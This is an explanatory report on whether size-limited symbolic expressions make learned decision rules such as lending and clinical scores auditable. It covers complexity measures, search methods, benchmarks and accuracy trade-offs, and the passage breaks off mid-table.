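# Can Short Symbolic Expressions Make Learned Decision Rules Auditable?

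## What is a size-limited expression, and what does an audit ask of a decision rule?

A decision rule is a function that turns facts about a case into a score or a decision. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. A learned decision rule is one that a program finds by searching for the function that best predicts how past cases turned out. Boosted trees are a strong standard of accuracy on tabular data. A boosted-tree model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Nobody can follow such a model by reading it. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, gives the example of a heart-disease model in which one measurement from an exercise test might appear in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds.

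One proposal for making learned decision rules auditable is to allow only short formulas. An expression is a formula built from inputs, constants and a fixed set of operators, which may include if-then conditions. A size limit caps the expression's size, depth or number of terms. Symbolic regression searches for an expression that is short and fits the data well. Its supporters hope that a regulator, a doctor or a rejected applicant could then audit the rule by reading it.

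### Measuring an expression

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant as

score = debt / income + 0.1 × late payments

and refuses anyone whose score exceeds 0.5. Debt is what the applicant owes, income is for one year, and late payments is a count. To draw the formula as a tree, put the plus sign at the top. One branch leads to the division sign, with debt and income below it. The other leads to the multiplication sign, with 0.1 and late payments below it. Every operator, constant and input is a node, so this tree has seven nodes. Its depth, the number of steps from the top to the furthest node, is two, and it uses three inputs. The cut-off adds a comparison sign and the constant 0.5, which brings the whole rule to nine nodes and a depth of three.

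These measures need not agree about which of two formulas is simpler:

| Formula | Nodes | Depth | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt / income + 0.1 × late payments | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| log(1 + debt / income) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| debt / income + (debt / income)² | 9 | 3 | 2 |

A limit of six nodes would admit only the logarithm. A depth limit of two would admit only the lender's original formula. A limit of two inputs would exclude that formula but admit the longest of the three expressions.

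Researchers have not settled on one measure either. Aldeia (2025) reports in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* that they usually count every symbol, but use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably while calculating them in different ways. One alternative gives each operator a weight, which is a guess at how hard people find it to understand, and multiplies that weight by the total complexity of the branches below it. If addition and multiplication weigh 1, division 2 and the logarithm 3, and each input or constant counts as 1, the lender's formula comes to 6 and the logarithm to 15, although the logarithm has fewer nodes.

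The count also depends on how the formula is written. The expression (debt + 0.1 × late payments × income) / income gives the same score as the lender's formula for everyone who has an income, but takes nine nodes instead of seven. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) therefore counts nodes after algebra software has simplified each expression, because each method in the field's standard benchmark reports its own measure. The permitted operators also affect the count, as de França shows in *A Greedy Search Tree Heuristic for Symbolic Regression* (2018). Writing sin x takes two nodes if sine is permitted, while approximating it over a limited range with a fraction in x and π takes 21.

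### Relatives of the free-form formula

Free-form expressions are one of several kinds of model that people propose to read directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) separates logical models, such as decision trees and rule lists, from scorecards, which are linear models with few inputs and whole-number weights. A size limit means something different for each kind of model.

| Family | How it reaches a score or decision | What a size limit caps |
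|---|---|---|
| Free-form expression | Any combination of the permitted operators | Nodes, depth or terms |
| Linear model | A weighted sum of the inputs | Inputs with a weight other than zero |
| Decision tree | A path of yes-or-no conditions that ends in a prediction | Leaves, or the length of the longest path |
| Rule list | If-then rules in a fixed order; the first match decides | Rules, and conditions within each rule |
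| Scorecard | Whole-number points for conditions met, compared with a threshold | Conditions, and the range of points |
| Additive model | A sum of one curve per input, sometimes with terms for pairs | Curves and pairs, and the steps in each curve |

The families overlap. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) turns a formula that multiplies inputs raised to fitted powers into a scorecard. In its worked example, the powers are +1.4 for credit utilisation, −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age. Rescaling them so that the largest is worth 5 points gives 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age. An applicant who meets the first two conditions gets 8 points, which is over the threshold of 6, so the card flags a likely default. The scorecard records only whether utilisation was above a cut-off, not how high it was.

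There is no common scale for ranking these families by readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods from most of them on 216 data sets. The researchers saw no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across kinds of model, so they used structural proxies such as tree size.

Even within one model family, a limit can apply to the whole model or to the part used for a single prediction. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a decision tree can have many nodes while any single case passes through only a few. Krishnamoorthy counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read on twelve data sets, most of them clinical. Boosted trees required 1,773 conditions on average to cover the whole model and 279 to follow one prediction. For an additive model the averages were 13,597 and 29,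 though one data set with 178 inputs inflates the larger figure, and the median was 514. By these averages, a patient who wants to know about one result would prefer the additive model, while a regulator who wants to approve the whole model would prefer the boosted trees. Krishnamoorthy adds that such counts measure a reviewer's workload but not how hard each condition is to understand.

### The rule itself, or an imitation of it

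A short formula can be the decision rule itself, so that the lender computes the score from it alone, or it can be a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a black box that stays in use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or proprietary. Training a simpler model on the outputs of a more complex one, which is called distillation, can produce either kind of formula. The distilled formula is a surrogate while the complex model stays in use, and becomes the decision rule if the lender retires that model and uses the formula instead.

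A surrogate cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, Rudin argues, the lender would not need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the original in 90% of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell which cases those are. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may use different features. Models that predict re-arrest typically use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data Rudin worked with. A surrogate could reproduce those predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the original does not use race.

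### Accuracy and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simplified model reproduces the outputs of the original, while accuracy is how well a model predicts what really happens. The share of correct predictions is a misleading measure of accuracy when the event is rare. In one of the data sets that Lumadjeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of card transactions are fraudulent, so a rule that never flags anything is right 99.83% of the time.

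AUROC avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, say a borrower who defaulted, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two defaulters have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three people who repaid have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The defaulter scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

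For rare events, researchers often prefer PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the rule flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the curve plots the two against each other across thresholds. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases, so readers need that share to interpret a score. On the card-fraud data, guessing scores about 0.002 and Lumadjeng and colleagues' full formula scores 0.677.

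They measure fidelity with Kendall's tau, which compares how two models order the same pairs of cases. A tau of 1 means the order is the same throughout, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Their results show why accuracy and fidelity need separate measures. On credit-card default data, they replaced a formula with a cruder one that keeps only some of the inputs and the direction of each one's effect. PR-AUC was 0.381 for the crude version and 0.380 for the original, yet tau was only 0.74, which means that the two formulas ordered roughly one pair of applicants in eight differently. The crude formula could therefore replace the original without losing accuracy, but it would often mislead as an account of how the original treated a particular applicant.

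### Six audit tasks

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed in advance. Those standards may be technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles (*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, 2025). Auditability is a system's capacity to undergo such an evaluation. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system works. According to them, an auditor also depends on documentation, logs and traceable data, none of which a formula contains.

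For a decision rule, "auditable" covers at least six separate tasks. The invented lender serves to illustrate them.

1. Recompute one decision. An applicant owes 14,000, earns 40,000 and has two late payments. The score is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55, so the refusal was correct under the rule. The auditor needs the formula, the cut-off and the inputs as they stood on the day. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) asks for a similar record, with an identifiable model version and stored thresholds, and treats it as an aid to review that does not guarantee a correct decision.

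2. See which inputs count, and in which direction. More debt raises the score and more late payments raise it too, while for anyone in debt a higher income lowers it. The size of one effect can depend on another input: an extra 1,000 of debt matters more to someone who earns little.

3. Compare thresholds with accepted standards. With no late payments, the lender refuses applicants once their debt passes half a year's income, and each late payment lowers that allowance by a tenth of a year's income. A credit officer can hold those figures against the bank's lending policy, as a doctor can hold a cut-off for blood pressure against a clinical guideline.

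4. Establish a property for every possible input. The lender might promise that nobody loses a loan by earning more. Since income appears only as a divisor, the promise looks safe, and it holds for everyone who owes money. It fails for a customer whose account is 2,000 in credit, entered as a debt of −2,000. With six late payments, that customer scores 0.4 on an income of 10,000 and 0.55 on an income of 40,000, and so gets the loan only at the lower income. Tests on past applicants would miss this if no such customer had applied.

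5. Measure outcomes by group. The formula does not mention sex or race, but refusal rates for two groups depend on their debts, incomes and payment records, which an auditor can learn only from data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups. For all but the smallest of these auditors, more queries to the model cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas a look at its internal workings cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The models under audit were small classifiers trained on synthetic data.

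6. Give the affected person a usable reason. "Your debt is 35% of your income and you have two late payments; with one fewer you would have qualified" is something the applicant can check, dispute or act on. Lipton sets a similar standard: the reasoning should rest on claims that someone could show to be false, with a way to change the decision if they are. Financial regulation often obliges lenders to give a reason of some kind.

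### The hope and the main doubts

The strongest hope for short rules is that a person can check the whole of a rule that is short enough to read. A nine-node rule fits on one line, and that line determines every decision the lender will make under it, including decisions about people unlike any in the data. The reader needs no sample of test cases and no second model to explain the first. De França expects such a reader to spot bias in the formula itself, because everything the model does is explicit there. Rudin goes further and holds that simple models often lose no significant accuracy on tables of meaningful inputs, in which case lenders would give up very little by using a rule that people can check.

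That last claim is open to doubt, since a size limit that suits a problem with three relevant inputs may be far too strict for one with fifty. Readability is also in question. Lipton denies that linear models, rules or trees are interpretable in themselves, because any of them can grow too large to follow. Lumadjeng and colleagues show a loan formula with 42 inputs that is fully written out but that hardly anyone could use. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions to test whether people can work out a short formula's output.

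A formula that people can read may still mislead them about the world. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The same data can also support more than one good formula. On breast-cancer data, Krishnamoorthy found two rules that picked out almost exactly the same patients, though one relied partly on variation in the radius of cell nuclei and the other partly on variation in their area. An auditor who approves the reasoning in one rule has not shown that it is the only reasoning the data support.

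Finally, publishing a formula does not prove that the lender uses it. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers some of an auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions and did not have the model detected the substitution with an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing.

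## How is an accurate expression found under a size limit?

Fitting the constants of a known formula is routine work. Symbolic regression has to find the formula as well. The analyst chooses the permitted operators, the inputs and a loss, which measures how far predictions fall from recorded outcomes. With a size limit of s, the task is to

minimise loss(f) over all expressions f with size(f) ≤ s.

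Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, state the problem in this way, with a limit on depth instead of size.

Suppose the invented lender has not yet settled on a formula, but has records of four old loans. Debt and income are in thousands.

| Loan | Debt | Income | Late payments | Share of loan lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 1 | 0.70 |
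| C | 10 | 50 | 2 | 0.40 |
| D | 27 | 30 | 0 | 0.90 |

Take the mean squared error as the loss: the average squared difference between the predicted and the recorded share. A search might return these four expressions:

| Nodes | Expression | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.0725 |
| 3 | debt / income | 0.0125 |
| 5 | debt / income + 0.075 | 0.0069 |
| 7 | debt / income + 0.1 × late payments | 0 |

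Together they form a Pareto front, meaning that the search found nothing both shorter and more accurate than any of them.

### Cap, penalty or front

A hard cap is the simplest limit. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source package that rejects any change that would take an expression over the permitted size or depth. PySR can also cap the size of the expression inside a given operator, such as an exponent, or forbid a sine within a sine. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* used PySR with a maximum size of 20 and a maximum depth of 7. On the loan data, a cap of five or six nodes yields debt / income + 0.075, which ignores late payments. The analyst has to set the cap before knowing how much accuracy two more nodes would add.

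A penalty adds a fixed amount per node to the loss. If that amount is below about 0.0031, the seven-node formula has the lowest total. Between 0.0031 and 0.03, debt / income has the lowest total, and above 0.03 the constant does. The five-node formula is on the front but never has the lowest total, because going from three nodes to five cuts the error by 0.0056, while going from five to seven cuts it by 0.0069. Any penalty small enough for the first step to lower the total is also small enough for the second to lower it further.

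A two-objective search treats error and size separately and returns the whole front. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025), in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*, prefer this because an analyst may not know in advance how much simplicity a problem needs or allows. To choose one expression from the front, they use the elbow method, which takes the point where the curve of error against size bends most sharply. PySR offers a score, which Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, define as the fall in the logarithm of the loss per added node. Suppose noise in the loan records gave the seven-node formula an error of 0.004 and left the other formulas' errors unchanged. The three steps along the front would score 0.88, 0.30 and 0.27, so the score alone would select debt / income, even though the longest formula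 has a third of its error.

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, lists other common rules: choosing by eye, fixing a size beforehand, or stopping where error on held-out data starts to rise. He objects that none has a rigorous justification, even though the choice of rule can change the result radically. In the lender's case, that choice determines whether late payments count against anyone. The published formula doesn't show how the choice was made, so an auditor also needs the rest of the Pareto front to review it.

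### Genetic programming on the loan data

Most programs that search for free-form expressions use genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed from the late 1980s. It keeps a population of expressions, changes them at random and favours those that predict well. PySR by default keeps 40 populations of 1,000 expressions each, all starting with three nodes. Three trees are enough to show the steps:

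| Starting tree | Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| debt / debt | 3 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 + 0.2 × late payments | 5 | 0.125 |
| income − debt | 3 | about 659 |

The program first computes each tree's fitness, here its error on the four loans. It then selects parents, usually by tournament, in which it draws a few trees at random and keeps the fittest. PySR draws 12 and takes the best nine times out of ten, so it sometimes selects a weaker tree. In a tournament between debt / debt and income − debt, debt / debt would normally win.

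Mutation changes one part of the winner. If it replaces the second "debt" with "income", the result is debt / income, and the error drops from 0.275 to 0.0125. Crossover swaps branches between two parents. Exchanging the whole of debt / income for the 0.5 in the other tree produces

debt / income + 0.2 × late payments

and, as the second child, the bare constant 0.5. The longer child has the right structure but the wrong constant. Its error is 0.0125, the same as that of debt / income, at more than twice the size, so a search that judged it now would probably discard it. A numerical optimiser prevents this by adjusting the constants before the comparison. It moves 0.2 to 0.1, and the error falls to zero. Early genetic programming drew constants at random and left their improvement to evolution, which Aldeia describes as slow and often poor at finding good values.

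PySR then replaces the oldest trees, not the weakest, with the new ones. This keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of formula. Algebra software also rewrites trees in shorter equivalent forms. If it had rewritten debt / debt as 1 at the start, the single mutation that led to debt / income would not have been possible, so Cranmer runs many rounds of mutation between simplifications.

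The cycle repeats until time runs out or the error is low enough. It is not guaranteed to find the best formula. Ferguson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*, warn that a different random starting point can lead to a very different formula.

### Why formulas grow

Without a size limit, genetic programming tends to produce ever longer expressions that predict no better, a problem known as bloat. For example, debt / income + (income − income) has seven nodes and makes exactly the same predictions as debt / income. A function can be written in many more long ways than short ones, so random changes that don't affect the error tend to add nodes. Extra nodes can also lower the error on known cases without improving predictions for new ones. As Desmond points out, a polynomial with enough terms passes through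 any set of points. A cubic in debt alone would match all four loans exactly but give no sensible forecast for a fifth.

Size caps and penalties limit this growth, but a heavy penalty can trap the search among short, inaccurate formulas. PySR therefore adjusts its penalty as it runs, multiplying each expression's error by a factor that rises with the number of recent expressions of the same size. This keeps any one size from crowding out the others.

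Simplifying expressions also helps. Aldeia groups branches that give nearly the same outputs on the data and replaces larger branches with smaller ones from the same group. This produced simpler and more accurate models in his tests. Because the replacement is approximate, the shorter formula may behave differently on cases unlike those in the data. Some researchers argue for keeping some redundancy because changes with no immediate effect let the search reach expressions it otherwise could not.

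### How many candidates there are

The need for random search follows from the number of candidates. Suppose every operator takes two arguments. A tree with m operators then has m + 1 leaves and 2m + 1 nodes. The number of possible shapes is the Catalan number C(m), which is 5 for three operators, 14 for four and 4,862 for nine. If the analyst permits addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and five leaf symbols (say three inputs and two constants), the number of trees is

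C(m) × 4^m × 5^(m+1).

| Nodes | Operators | Trees | Time at a million trees a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 200,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | 11.2 million | 11 seconds |
| 19 | 9 | about 1.2 × 10^16 | nearly 400 years |

Many of these trees are duplicates, since a + b and b + a count separately. Bartlett and colleagues counted the duplicates among formulas in one variable with up to ten nodes. Of 5.2 million valid trees, only 134,234 were distinct after their software merged reordered, algebraically equivalent and otherwise interchangeable forms. This reduces the number of trees by a factor of about 39, which is less than the increase from one further operator in the table above. Constants enlarge the search, because a constant that can take any value turns each tree into an infinite family, and the program has to run an optimiser to find the best member.

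### What the hardness proof shows

Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that no fast method can solve every case exactly, unless fast methods also exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, unbounded subset sum, which is to decide whether adding whole numbers from a list, each used as often as needed, can give an exact target. With 6, 10 and 15, the target 31 is reachable as 6 + 10 + 15, but 29 is not reachable. The equivalent symbolic regression problem has a data set with one row, where the three inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and the outcome is the target, and permits only the plus sign. Every expression is then a sum of inputs, possibly with repeats. An expression with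 zero error exists exactly when the target is reachable, so a fast and exact method for symbolic regression would also solve unbounded subset sum quickly. If constants are also permitted, adding a second row in which every input and the outcome are zero forces any added constant to be zero, so the argument still holds.

This result concerns the worst case for finding an expression that is exactly optimal on the training data. The constructed problem demands zero error, which no lender expects, and has no size limit. With a limit of nine nodes, the count in the table grows with the fifth power of the number of leaf symbols, so fifty symbols instead of five would mean 100,000 times as many trees, about 1.1 trillion. Searching them would take a lot of computation, but this is not the kind of growth that the theorem concerns. For short formulas, the practical obstacle is the number of trees,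 which increases quickly as the limit rises.

### Searching everything

A program can try every formula with fewer than roughly ten nodes. Bartlett and colleagues' method generates all expression trees up to the size limit, removes duplicates and fits the constants in the rest. Its first version handled only one input variable. Desmond estimates that a search up to ten nodes takes about 200 processor-hours, and expects that even far more computing power would raise the limit by little more than one node.

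Desmond compared the exhaustive search with five other programs on 100,000 noise-free points from a single unknown curve. The exhaustive search found the curve, a normal distribution, at seven nodes. Operon, a genetic programming system, found the same curve in a longer form with 11 nodes. PySR and the remaining three returned only approximations. This shows that a front produced by random search may miss a short, exact formula. Desmond also concludes that most symbolic regression programs fail even on very simple problems, but one curve cannot support so general a claim.

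Desmond ranks the formulas by description length, the amount of information needed to state a formula and correct its errors. Stating a formula with k nodes of n different kinds takes k × ln n units, and its constants add more. For debt / income that is 3 × ln 3, or 3.3. The lender's seven-node formula has seven kinds of node, so it needs 7 × ln 7, or 13.6, before its constant. It therefore ranks higher only if it reduces the information needed to correct errors by more than 10.3 units. Measuring size and accuracy in the same unit removes the need for a hand-picked penalty. But the evidence for a better fit accumulates with every case, so, as Aldeia notes, larger data sets favour longer formulas. Readers can't follow longer formulas just because there is more data, so a bank with a million loans might still need a hard cap on size.

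### Proving that no better short rule exists

Programs can give guarantees for longer rules if the rules are restricted to a narrower form. Virgolin and Pissis observe that exact methods generally work this way, excluding most possible models from the start.

CORELS, which Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2017, finds accurate, short rule lists. The analyst first converts the inputs into yes-or-no conditions, such as "more than two late payments". CORELS then minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, plus a fixed penalty for each rule. It builds lists from the top, and later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so it can rule out many lists from their opening rules alone. For example, if the penalty is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and a 20% error rate, its total is 0.23. If the first two rules of another list already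 misclassify 22% of all cases, every list that begins with them has a total of at least 0.24, and CORELS can discard them all unexamined. Once it has examined or discarded every possibility, the best remaining list is provably optimal.

RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Rudin, applies a similar idea to scorecards. As it searches for whole-number points, it keeps both the best card found and a lower bound on the loss of any permitted card. If that card's loss equals the bound, the card is optimal. If time runs out first, the difference between the two is the most by which any other permitted card could reduce the loss. FasterRisk, published in 2022, is faster but provides no such guarantee. It finds several good models with fractional weights and few inputs, then scales and rounds the weights into points.

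If a regulator asked whether a better scorecard of the same length was possible, a lender with a certificate of optimality could answer, but a lender that used a genetic program could say only that its search had not found a better one. The certificate covers only the training data, the conditions the analyst supplied and the chosen form of rule. For example, a scorecard with separate thresholds for debt and income can be the best of its kind and still do worse than a formula that divides debt by income.

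### How the methods compare

SRBench, a benchmark that William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, was the first large comparison of symbolic regression methods. It tested 14 methods on 252 problems, of which *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* counts 130 with a known formula and 122 without. Virgolin and Pissis report that Operon produced the most accurate formulas, while another genetic programming method, GP-GOMEA, did best at combining fair accuracy with short expressions. *SRBench++*, a follow-up from 2024, reports that the original results favoured genetic programming on real-world tables. However, about half of the problems without a known formula belonged to one family of artificial problems.

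Its successor is smaller and more careful. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 data sets, with an hour of training per run on one processor core. They counted nodes the same way for every method. No method was best on every data set. On the 12 general-purpose tables, the strongest methods included GP-GOMEA, GPZGD and Brush, which all use genetic programming. Aldeia helped to develop Brush. Most of the leading methods fit their constants numerically. The ranking uses the best of each method's 30 runs, so a lender who runs a program once should expect a worse result.

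The other 12 data sets come from science, and most have an accepted equation for comparison. For each, Aldeia and colleagues list the formula that came closest to the accepted equation in size and accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome.

| Data set | Nodes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance of galaxies (Hubble) | 3 | 0.86 |
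| Period and brightness of stars (Leavitt) | 3 | 0.97 |
| Distance and orbital period of planets (Kepler) | 10 | 1.00 |
| Pressure of an ideal gas | 14 | 0.99 |
| Gravitational force (Newton) | 16 | 0.90 |
| Radiation of a hot body (Planck) | 24 | 1.00 |
| Supernovae | 29 | 1.00 |

A three-node expression is enough for one law, while a 16-node expression fits another less well. A good fit did not mean that a method had found the law, and only Leavitt's equation was recovered in its accepted form. The formula for Kepler's data fits six planets almost perfectly with a hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off, whereas real orbital periods keep growing with distance. A reader who took that formula for the law would badly mispredict the period of a more distant planet. All 24 data sets have numeric targets rather than yes-or-no decisions, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about rules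 for loans or diagnoses.

### Language models as a source of candidates

Neural networks can also propose formulas. Some developers train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on millions of artificial equations to produce a formula directly from a table of data. This is fast, but Ferguson and colleagues reported in October 2026 that such networks, and those trained by reinforcement learning, still perform worse than genetic algorithms overall. The pre-trained networks do poorly on data unlike what they were trained on.

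General language models can also guide the search by using the meanings of variable names. Given "debt" and "income", a language model can suggest dividing one by the other, while a genetic program treats the names as arbitrary symbols. Hong and colleagues describe systems that use language models to revise candidates after seeing their errors, or to extract ideas from successful formulas and pass them to a genetic program. The loss and the size limit still determine which candidates survive. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) combines a language model with multi-objective evolution, so the search again optimises more than accuracy.

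Hong and colleagues used a hybrid of this kind to explain how 2,640 people chose between two risky investments. A language model and an evolutionary search both proposed expressions, and the program sorted the results by concept to guide later proposals. For people who saw only the basic probabilities, the best formulas used visible quantities, such as the chance of a sale after the investment, and did not require the exact expected payoff.

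Xia and Wang (2026) argue in *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* that a new proposal helps only if the existing candidates largely duplicate one another, the proposal differs from any combination of them, and that difference relates to what remains unexplained. One set of 100 formulas for predicting share returns carried only about as much independent information as 29 unrelated formulas. Proposals in the style of a language model helped most in sets with heavy duplication, while random proposals yielded nothing useful. The advantage disappeared as the candidates became more varied. For a lender with three inputs and a limit of nine nodes, a program could try every formula, and a language model would at most save some time.

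## How much accuracy does a size limit cost?

The best rule that a size limit permits can be much less accurate than a model with no limit. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Others report data, including credit records, on which long models score several points higher in AUROC (a point is 0.01). Recent experiments suggest that dropping weak inputs from a rule usually reduces accuracy very little, while turning the remaining numbers into yes-or-no conditions can reduce it a great deal.

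### The case that little is lost

Rudin claims that neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no significantly better than a rule list or logistic regression on tables of meaningful inputs that an analyst has prepared. A random forest averages many decision trees, and logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

Rudin gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found used few inputs.

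In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. An additive model she helped build won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. But additive models can run to thousands of steps, so this result supports readable models in general more than it supports nine-node formulas.

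### Why a short, accurate rule may exist

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given kind whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. If the best decision tree misclassifies 20% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models of that kind that belong to the set.

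If many models are accurate, one of them is more likely to be short. Suppose that one model in 100,000 is accurate enough, and treat the 200,000 seven-node trees counted earlier as a random sample of all models. The chance that at least one tree is accurate enough is then about 86%. If only one model in ten million is accurate enough, the chance falls to 2%. Short formulas are not really a random sample, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr instead assume that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. Under that assumption, a large enough Rashomon set contains a simple model near one of its complex members.

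They also measured how the Rashomon ratio changes as models grow. On all 52 data sets they tried, increasing model size at first reduced the training error. After a certain point, the error stayed almost constant while the ratio fell. Raising the size limit past that point allows many more models but barely improves accuracy.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large for data about people because the outcomes are noisy. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of release depends partly on events that no database records, such as finding a job. Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in real data sets range from 8% to 38.5%.

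Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of cases and another 15%, and then random noise reverses 20% of the recorded outcomes. The first model's measured error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the second's becomes 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so a four-point margin that would have excluded the second model now includes it. The noise also makes the measured error rates less certain. In a sample of 400 cases, the standard deviation of the first model's error rate rises from 1.5 points to 2.2.

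According to Semenova and colleagues, noise tends to widen the gap between a model's performance on training cases and on new ones. An analyst who sees this gap when testing on held-out data tends to switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are nearly as good as the best. This share is called the Rashomon ratio. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. They showed on 19 data sets that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that this holds even if a complex process produced the data. A short rule may therefore predict as well as any other without describing how defaults really come about.

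The argument has two limits. A shallower tree may still have far more than nine nodes, and noise matters less as data accumulate. In Semenova and colleagues' bound on the gap between training and new cases, the main term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. With a million loans instead of a thousand, it is about 32 times smaller, other things being equal. A large lender may therefore have enough data to gain accuracy from a complex model even if a small clinic does not.

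### The case that a limit costs accuracy

Much of the evidence that simpler models lose accuracy comes from credit scoring. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors consistently gained three to five points of AUROC. In their own tests on Taiwanese credit-card customers, logistic regression reached an AUROC of about 0.719. Adding a correction from boosted trees raised this to 0.776, about the same as boosted trees alone. The same correction added only 1.5 points on survey data from four East African countries, where the models predicted whether someone had a bank account, as a stand-in for a lending decision.

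Critics of size limits also point to data where many inputs each contribute a little, so a rule limited to five inputs has to ignore most of the evidence. Interactions between inputs cause a different problem. Suppose patients are at risk when exactly one of two blood markers is high. If each marker is high in half of all patients, independently of the other, neither marker predicts risk alone, and a program that screens inputs one at a time will discard both. The rule is short, so the loss comes from the search and not from the size limit.

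### One equation, four simplifications

Lumadjeng and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how much each kind of simplification reduces accuracy. They fitted one equation to each of four financial data sets, then simplified each equation in stages to make it easier to read and tested every version as a classifier. Each equation raises every input to a fitted power and multiplies the results, and a further function turns the product into a probability.

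Their earlier credit-card example shows what changes at each stage. Suppose pruning, which removes the inputs with the weakest powers, has left only credit utilisation, months employed and age. The constant c is positive.

| Version | Rule | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned equation | c × utilisation^1.4 / (months^0.9 × age^0.4) | The weakest inputs |
| Directional rule | utilisation / (months × age) | Also the strength of each effect |
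| Scorecard | 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for short employment, 1 for low age; flag at 6 | The weakest inputs, exact values and most detail about strength |
| Tally | Flag if at least two of the three conditions hold | The weakest inputs, exact values and all strengths |

The points are the powers, scaled so that the largest is worth 5 and then rounded, with a minimum of 1 point per condition. The scorecard and the tally can disagree. For example, a young applicant with a short work history and low utilisation meets two conditions, which is enough for the tally to flag a likely default, but the applicant's 4 points are too few for the scorecard to flag one. Both ignore how far utilisation is above its cut-off, whereas in the equation, doubling rescaled utilisation multiplies the score by 2.6.

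The table gives PR-AUC on held-out data, averaged over five random splits:

| Version | Loan default | Account fraud | Credit-card default | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.647 | 0.380 | 0.677 |
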